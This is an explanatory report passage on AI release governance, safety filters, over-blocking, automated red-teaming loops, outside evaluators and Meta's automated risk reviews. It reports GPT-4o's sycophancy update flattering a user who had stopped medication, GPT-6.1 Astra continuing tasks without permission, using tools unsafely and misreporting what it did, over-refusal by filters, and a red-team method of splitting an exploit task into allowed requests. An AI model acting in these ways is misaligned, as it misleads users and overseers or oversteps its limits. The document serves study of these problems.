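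Anthropic kept restrictions on biology research even though it judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. The restrictions would limit the damage if that judgement were wrong. Much of the burden falls on drug researchers, because Fable passes their professional questions to another model.

Vetting is meant to let such people do work that the filters would otherwise block. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and each relaxes the safeguards that interfere with its members' work. But Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine researcher in Brazil could not get it, even for legitimate work.

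Over-blocking also drives away customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, Help Net Security reports. Because companies have a commercial interest in believing this, outsiders should test the safeguards again each time a company reduces its blocking.

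Users also need to know when a filter has affected an answer. For a short time after Fable 5's launch, hidden restrictions could change its answers to some questions about language-model research. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions were meant to stop competitors from using the model to build rivals. Anthropic withdrew them on June 10 and admitted that it had been wrong not to tell users. People who don't know about a restriction can't report when it wrongly affects them, so the company loses one of its best sources of information about false alarms.

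### Which blocked requests are someone's job

People who build a filter need someone to tell them what ordinary work looks like. A nurse might ask how much insulin would be dangerous for a patient weighing 50 kilograms. A careful nurse checks this before giving an injection, but out of context the question could also come from a poisoner. A pharmacist who read 200 randomly chosen blocked requests could estimate how many came from work like this and suggest how to reword the filter's rule. The sample would still leave out nurses who had stopped using the product.

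Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual use means that both attackers and defenders could benefit. Taking malicious software apart to see how it works counts as benign because defenders need to do it. Breaking into a computer system is high-risk dual use, although clients hire security professionals to do this to their own systems. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as getting past antivirus software.

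Beneficial work in biology can also involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed its filter in the weeks after launch. Staff rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for feedback. They then used the rules to produce new training examples, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

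In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. Users could get Fable's help with everyday tasks such as interpreting lab results, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Having experts correct the filter's rules is an efficient use of their time, because one corrected rule can improve thousands of training examples and, through them, the filter's decisions.

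Experts can't always tell from a request whether to allow it. An authorised security tester and a criminal may type the same words, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what permission. Checking users' credentials can help tell the two apart in cases where a better filter can't.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into pieces that are each ordinary work. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well alone. A security expert reviewing the requests to Fable one at a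 time might have approved them all, and would have been correct under the policy. Detecting this approach requires looking for patterns across many requests, which is one reason to keep users' data.

Experts also have their own priorities. A security tester who loses an hour a day to false alarms may want a looser filter than a specialist who investigates attacks on hospitals would. A company should consult both, and should not expect them to agree on how much to block just because they know the same field.

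### Loops that find failures and train them away

Some companies now automate both finding failures and fixing them. In the simplest version, one model writes attacks, and developers train the target model to give safe replies to those that worked. The first model then attacks the retrained target again. *ReSI* (2026) describes an earlier system, MART, that works this way. Anthropic uses a similar process for its cybersecurity filters, repeatedly adding attacks from automated red teamers to the filters' training data.

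OpenAI has done this on a very large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, improving by competing against models learning to resist it. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. The researchers hope that each generation of the attacker will help make the next generation of models safer. But so far they have trained it less on attacks over several turns and on attempts to obtain forbidden content, so a chatbot that handles long conversations with distressed people would need separate testing.

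Training on automatically found failures may fix only those kinds of failure. *AutoRed* (2025) tested this by training Llama3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 automatically generated attacks. The model became much more resistant to new attacks in a similar style. On a set from a different source, the attack success rate fell by 25.2%, so some of the protection carried over. Scores on a general conversation test stayed stable, but that test doesn't check whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. If training rewards only safe replies to attacks, a model can do well by refusing almost everything.

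A loop can also train a model to fit its judge's mistakes. If the pharmacy's judge tends to mark exact doses as dangerous, training will teach the chatbot to avoid giving them, and the defect rate will fall as the advice gets worse. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) criticises earlier automated searches for relying on fixed, generic criteria that often led them away from a model's real weaknesses. It instead trains the evaluator along with the attacker and the defender. This may keep the criteria relevant, but if the evaluator changes between rounds, a better score no longer proves that the defender has improved.

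Even with a perfect judge, choosing the best result from many rounds can make a system look improved when it isn't. Suppose a loop produces 20 versions of a chatbot, all with a true defect rate of 4%, and the team tests each one on 500 conversations. A version fails 20 of them on average, but if the versions' failures are unrelated, the best-scoring version will typically fail only about 12, or 2.4%. The team would release that version believing they had removed 40% of the failures, though its true defect rate is still 4%.

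The remedy is a separate test that the loop never uses. The pharmacy could ask its pharmacists to write one without seeing the automated attacks, and to include harmless questions from real customers as well as dangerous ones. The team would run this test only on the version it had already chosen. If the team then used the results to choose a different version, it would need a new test to evaluate that version.

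## Who decides on release, and what happens when the evidence conflicts

After the last test, someone has to decide whether to release the version the team has chosen. The decision is easy when the automated scores, the expert testers' judgements and the first users' responses all support the same choice, but they conflicted at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, that the company released and then withdrew within days. For such an update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the model's training separately and then combine them. These changes were meant to help the model make better use of users' feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and recent information, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

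One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to better ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

OpenAI then ran the combined model through its standard test sets, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update.

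Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but the release process did not test for it.

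The company had to weigh good numbers against a vague complaint, and it went with the numbers, mainly because the users who had tried the update liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. In one user report collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a person who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

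OpenAI concluded that launching had been the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

In its account, OpenAI writes "we decided" without identifying who made the decision, so a reader can't tell whether the testers spoke to the person who overruled them. Georgetown Law asks who authorised the release, what result would have stopped it and how OpenAI verified its fixes. Three months after the rollback, the company had published only general descriptions of those fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to check them.

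### How much a tester's doubts should count

One case can't show that a company should stop a launch whenever an expert feels uneasy. OpenAI explained this launch in public because it went badly. If the testers had felt equally uneasy about every earlier update, and those launches had gone well, their unease in April would have been no evidence of a problem. Companies rarely publish accounts of launches that succeeded after a tester complained. When a company blocks an update because of a mistaken complaint, it may never learn of the mistake, because the update never reaches users.

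An invented example shows what a company would need to know. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers flag 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule:

chance that a flagged update is bad = (0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 ÷ 0.22, or about 14%

In 1,000 updates, the testers would flag 30 of the 50 bad ones and 190 of the 950 good ones. A company that blocked every flagged update would needlessly delay about six good ones for each bad one it stopped. Blocking is therefore right if a bad launch is more than about six times as harmful as a needless delay.

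Of the 780 updates that testers didn't flag, 20 would be bad, or 2.6%. Blocking one of these updates makes sense only if a bad launch is more than 38 times as harmful as a delay. So the flag should change the decision when a bad launch is between about 6 and 38 times as harmful as a delay. Below that range, the company should launch whether or not the testers object. Above it, the company should not release any update on this evidence, because even an unflagged one is too risky. A change to the pharmacy chatbot's greeting probably falls below the range, and a change to its insulin advice probably falls above it.

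For the GPT-4o update, the ratio seems to have been at least six. Delaying an update to a chatbot's personality does little harm, while releasing this one exposed a very large number of people to it, including some in a mental health crisis. On these figures, OpenAI should have held it back. But if testers flag 40% of good updates instead of 20%, the chance that a flagged update is bad falls to 7%, and the ratio needed rises to almost 13. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to updates that turn out well.

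OpenAI also had to weigh the testers' doubts against the A/B test. A good result is reassuring only if the suspected fault would have made that result less likely. Flattery might not have done so, because people tend to like it. If, for example, 90% of flattering updates and 80% of good updates do well in A/B tests, a good result raises the chance that a flagged update is bad from 14% to 15%. If the testers had instead suspected a fault that users dislike, such as garbled answers, and only 30% of updates with that fault did well, the same result would have cut the chance from 14% to 6%.

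OpenAI's training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and the A/B test then measured whether it pleased them. The favourable result largely repeated the training signal, so it should have counted for very little against the testers' judgement.

A company can also run a short test before deciding whether to launch or block an update. If a needless week's delay would cost $1 million and a bad launch $5 million, the company shouldn't block a flagged update for a week, because the ratio is below six. But a one-day test for the suspected fault would cost only about $140,000. If it caught 80% of the bad updates that testers had flagged and rarely failed a good one, it would save about $560,000 on average (14% × 80% × $5 million). To design that test, someone at OpenAI would first have had to ask the testers which replies felt wrong.

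A company can also measure how good its testers' instincts are. Each tester could write down any concern before seeing the scores or talking to colleagues, and the company could record how each update turned out. If two testers flagged the same update independently, the chance that it was bad would rise to 32%. It would rise less if they had already discussed the update with each other.

The company would need to keep such a record for a long time to estimate what share of bad updates the testers catch, because only two or three in 50 would be bad. But it would soon learn roughly how often they flag good ones. It could check whether some of the updates it had blocked were actually bad by offering them to volunteers, perhaps in the opt-in trials that OpenAI promised after the rollback.

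OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals without saying how strong a signal has to be. If its testers behaved like those in the example, blocking every flagged update would stop more than a fifth of all updates, and 86% of the blocked updates would have been fine.

### Who decides at three companies

Frontier developers have written down who makes release decisions about the most severe risks, such as weapons and loss of control over AI. The rules are less detailed for faults like flattery.

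The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases that depend on it. The officer also approves individual release decisions where the policy applies.

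Afterwards, the two share the decision and the criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. Since the criticism goes with the report, a dissenting expert's doubts should reach people above the chief executive, though possibly after a release. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models.

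According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that the committee would have authority to delay a launch, which gives it a clearer power to refuse than Anthropic's board has in ordinary cases.

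OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group sees.

According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. For models with the most dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind (2025) promised that staff would write a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company would make the model generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved that case.

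| Company | Who prepares the case or recommends | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve cases that rely heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Board committee oversees and can delay launches |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Launch Review forum and a governance body | Outside experts, when the company considers it necessary |

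All of these decision-makers work for or oversee the company that will earn money from the release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's latest framework for its thin governance section and for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic at least names the two roles accountable for a decision, but its policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. A second approver adds little protection if the chief executive can overrule them.

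Anthropic also gives other employees ways to object. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Employees can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. These routes are better suited to reporting a breach than to raising a vague feeling that a model is slightly off, because a model can be slightly off without any rule being broken.

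### What a crossed threshold sets in motion

Crossing a threshold usually obliges a company to investigate and add safeguards, and people then decide whether it has done enough. A threshold that automatically stopped a release could remove some of this discretion.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, to give warning that a model is getting close. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but a company under pressure to release would also want to conclude that it was.

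In an early case in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had released a preview of the model and responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Google expected that a later version might reach the critical level within months.

The one automatic consequence in Google's rules favours release. Google deems a model's risk acceptable under the framework if the assessment finds that the model has reached none of the listed levels. If it has reached one, people weigh how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, what harm similar models have done and what other public models can already do. Google acknowledges that this analysis is partly subjective. A mistaken finding of a dangerous ability therefore leads to further discussion, which may not happen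 when a test misses one.

OpenAI's framework bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The possibility that Astra had crossed a threshold was enough for OpenAI to act. In August 2026, the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI later released Astra as a critical model.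 Reaching the company's highest threshold therefore led to delays and tighter safeguards but did not prevent release. OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic used to have a stricter trigger for stopping training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

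In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can contain the risk of a catastrophe. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close to having such a model and cannot contain that risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

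*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but Anthropic still issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one that allowed the trust to demand an outside review.

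It is hard to write a threshold that works by itself. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the speed would make them 81 times better, because two years' progress would happen in one. The July version makes clear that progress must speed up overall. If AI tools doubled the pace but other causes halved it, the model would not cross the threshold.

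Recent evidence comes close to that line. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

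That may not mean the threshold has been crossed, because the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and models do best on well-specified tasks. But METR's comparison may also understate the change, because it compared the current pace with that of a year earlier, when AI was already helping. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest long period of progress without much help from AI. There is no formula for deciding which difference matters more, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to judge.

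Another problem with the marginal-risk argument is that it can justify every release after the first. Suppose one company releases a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A second company could truthfully argue that releasing its similar model adds almost nothing, because a criminal who can't use it will use the first. A third could then say the same about both. But each model gives criminals another set of safeguards to try, and withdrawing the first would no longer remove the danger. Anthropic's requirement that its board and trust approve such arguments is a useful check. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the policy also lets the company say publicly that it considers the industry's overall risk too high, even as it proceeds.

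Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not set these thresholds alone, just as food and drug manufacturers can't be the only judges of their own products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin for uncertainty. Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders would also struggle to write thresholds that last. But when a threshold needs revising, a body that doesn't profit from the release would have less reason to raise it.

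A company could adopt part of this now by blocking release by default when a system crosses a threshold. Named people could override the block, but only if they gave written reasons. Google DeepMind's requirement for an approved safety case works similarly.

### What the rules require

NIST's framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, until they can manage the risk.

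The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define in advance when a severe risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge that the risk meets their criteria. Otherwise they must act, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. Of these rules, the Code comes closest to governing the release decision, but the company still writes the criteria and is the first to apply them.

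American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to explain how its practices fit this law and the EU code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Bad publicity and pressure from customers may well deter these companies more than the fine would.

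Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A yearly audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own procedures. But a company may release several models between audits, so the auditor will often be reviewing release decisions months after the models reached users.

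None of these state laws would cover the pharmacy, which develops no frontier model. They also focus on catastrophic risks, so they probably would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery. The pharmacy would have to rely on other law, such as medical device and consumer protection rules, and on a person it appoints with the power to refuse a release.

### What outside evaluators can do

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge at a meeting with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the companies' safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and came with no new regulation.

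Lack of time is one of the evaluators' main difficulties. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

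Four days may be enough to run an existing set of questions but not to investigate a strange answer. The company would also have planned its launch before it received the evaluators' findings, and would have to weigh a worrying but uncertain result against a fixed date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies hold all the bargaining power, and wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois has taken a step in that direction with company audits, but these aren't the same as testing each model before release.

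Embedding evaluators inside a company is meant to give them more time and information. Anthropic first announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies as part of a business relationship, and NPR notes that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) states that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

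Embedded evaluators can see problems that a final report leaves out. At OpenAI in April 2025, an evaluator with access to internal discussions could have seen that testers had doubts and that no test measured sycophancy, and could have asked why the company trusted the A/B result. The agreements give evaluators the right to report but not to stop a release, so their influence depends on whether the company, the public or a government acts on what they write.

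Employee-like access may also make evaluators think more like employees. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products encourage a cordial relationship with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal ties to the companies' employees. METR takes no other payment from AI companies, and it criticised Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 despite these ties. Still, an evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism.

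Complete separation between evaluators and companies would be hard to achieve. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. A company or regulator can partly manage this by using several evaluators with different funders and publishing their disagreements.

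Anthropic's formal outside review also comes too late to inform a release decision. The company requires a review only when a Risk Report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust requests one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but that would still be too late to inform the release decision.

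### Two companies that held models back

A model's behaviour was also the reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had planned an October launch. Internal tests found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

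CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when the task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but its persistence also made it overstep those limits. A test that counted only completed tasks could have rewarded that persistence.

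This decision suggests that OpenAI now treats bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it promised after the GPT-4o rollback. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promise to act on testers' impressions, because here its tests for the fault had already detected it. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the reports don't specify the bar, so outsiders can't check whether the next model meets the same standard.

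Anthropic's November pause on general releases, which is to last until its safeguards against misuse improve, raises the same question. Entrepreneur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security projects. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. No specific incident prompted the training delay.

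Anthropic had been publicly traded for 11 days when it announced the pause. A newly listed company has strong reasons to keep releasing products, and Scripps News describes the pressure on Anthropic to meet investors' expectations while keeping to its safety values. The pause is evidence that a company can accept a commercial cost without a law forcing it to. It would be more informative if Anthropic published, before resuming, how often its filters must stop harmful requests and how many harmless ones they may block. Without those figures, people outside the company won't know whether it resumed because the filters improved or because it was no longer willing to wait.

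Anthropic's chief executive also wants to limit companies' discretion, including his own company's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI's role in building its successors and control the pace of frontier development more generally. According to WPXI, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Unlike a company, a regulator enforcing the law would not be judging its own product, but it would still face conflicting evidence and have to decide whether safety and security had improved enough.

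## Automated approval and rules for passing cases to people

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release few enough models for people to discuss each one. A company that changes its apps thousands of times a year can't hold a meeting about every change, so it may let software approve some of them. The best-documented example is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Meta's product reviews

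For years, Meta's staff reviewed almost every new feature for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. The Hans India's *Meta Replaces Privacy and Risk Teams with AI, Sparking Oversight Concerns* traces the division that ran these reviews to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

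Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the project's risks and what the team must do about them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met those requirements. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team now decides whether to request a review. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds that, according to the news site The Information, privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

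Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true, because a change in a sensitive area can be low-risk, such as a new font on a parental-controls page. The safety of the process therefore depends on who sorts the changes by risk and how well they do it.

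Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them. Anything that the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. These rules are easier to inspect than a language model's judgement, but they can use only the answers to the questionnaire. If the pharmacy's form has no question about whether relatives share an account, the software can't apply a rule about shared accounts or detect that one is needed.

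A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Some earlier self-assessments, he said, had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger still saw room for some automation. So did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and thinks reviews can't be both fast and good without more AI.

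The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, rejects automated approval altogether. In EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can't identify new risks because it only repeats patterns from earlier assessments. That claim is too strong, since models have devised new methods of attack in red-teaming tests. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue more convincingly that a tool that learns from Meta's past approvals will also learn how much risk Meta used to accept, and that greater accuracy would only make it copy that standard more closely.

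One of Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's own examples counts against relying on Meta's human reviewers. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved an internal policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want outsiders to scrutinise risk assessments and companies to publish them, which would help whether a person or a tool had assessed the risks.

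### Job cuts and missing results

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reports that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that automation had reduced the need for some roles and was producing "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Protti gave no number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported losses at more than 100. Cuts like these affect how well a company can pass cases to people. If a tool flags 50 projects a week and the remaining staff can study only 20, the company has to rush the reviews, delay the projects or make the tool flag fewer.

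Meta described the system again in March 2026. According to Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems.

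That description leaves open whether an expert checks every first pass before launch or only a sample afterwards. The tool is making recommendations if experts check every case, but if they check only a sample, it is approving most changes by itself and the experts are measuring how well it does so. Protti also writes that manual processes should become the fallback, which suggests the second arrangement, at least for routine changes.

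Meta claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for them. Neither its 2025 reply to NPR nor Protti's 2026 account reports what the audits of automated decisions found. Useful figures would include how many approvals Meta later reversed and how many serious problems appeared per 1,000 launches before and after the change. The European Union might also offer a comparison, because Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products there. Different laws and users would complicate the comparison, but if the same feature caused far more problems in one region than in the other, the difference would be worth investigating.

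The company has published results for a different task, finding posts and accounts that break its rules. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for this over the next few years. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* reports that the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results are impressive, but moderators see millions of similar posts and can soon learn which decisions were wrong. A product reviewer has to predict how people will use a product that doesn't exist yet, and may wait months to learn whether the prediction was right.

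### When a review is worth its cost

A company can work out roughly which changes a person should review. A review prevents a serious harm only if the tool has missed the harm and the reviewer then catches it. If q is the chance that the tool misses a serious harm in a given change, h the chance that a reviewer would catch it, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the review, the company should send the change to a person when:

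q × h × L > c

Suppose a review costs $2,000, a serious harm would cost $5 million, and reviewers catch 70% of the harms that the tool misses. Review is then worth its cost if q, the chance that the tool has missed a harm in a given change, exceeds 2,000 ÷ (0.7 × 5,000,000), which is about 0.06%, or one change in 1,750. For a change that could cost at most $50,000, q would have to exceed about 6%.

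The result depends heavily on what the company counts as a cost of review. If waiting for a reviewer also delays the launch, at a cost of $20,000, c rises to $22,000, and review is worth its cost only if the tool misses a harm in more than one change in 160. A manager under pressure to launch could justify skipping most reviews by estimating a high cost of delay.

The company might also count only its own losses. If users bear $4.5 million of the $5 million loss and the company bears $500,000, a company that ignores its users' share will tolerate ten times as many misses. The former Meta executive had this in mind when warning about "negative externalities", the costs that a product imposes on other people. The formula doesn't specify whose losses belong in L or how many dollars an injury is worth, so someone with authority over the release has to make and defend those choices.

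When h is low, the company would often do better to improve its reviewers than to review fewer changes, even though the calculation supports fewer reviews. For example, if reviewers approve almost everything and catch only 10% of missed harms, review is worthwhile only when q exceeds 0.4%.

### Auditing what the tool approved

To use the rule, a company needs to know q, and the cases that the tool passes to people can't reveal it. The company has to take a random sample of the changes that the tool approved and have experts review them thoroughly. By the shortcut for tests without a failure, the number of clean audits needed is 3 divided by the rate at which review starts to pay:

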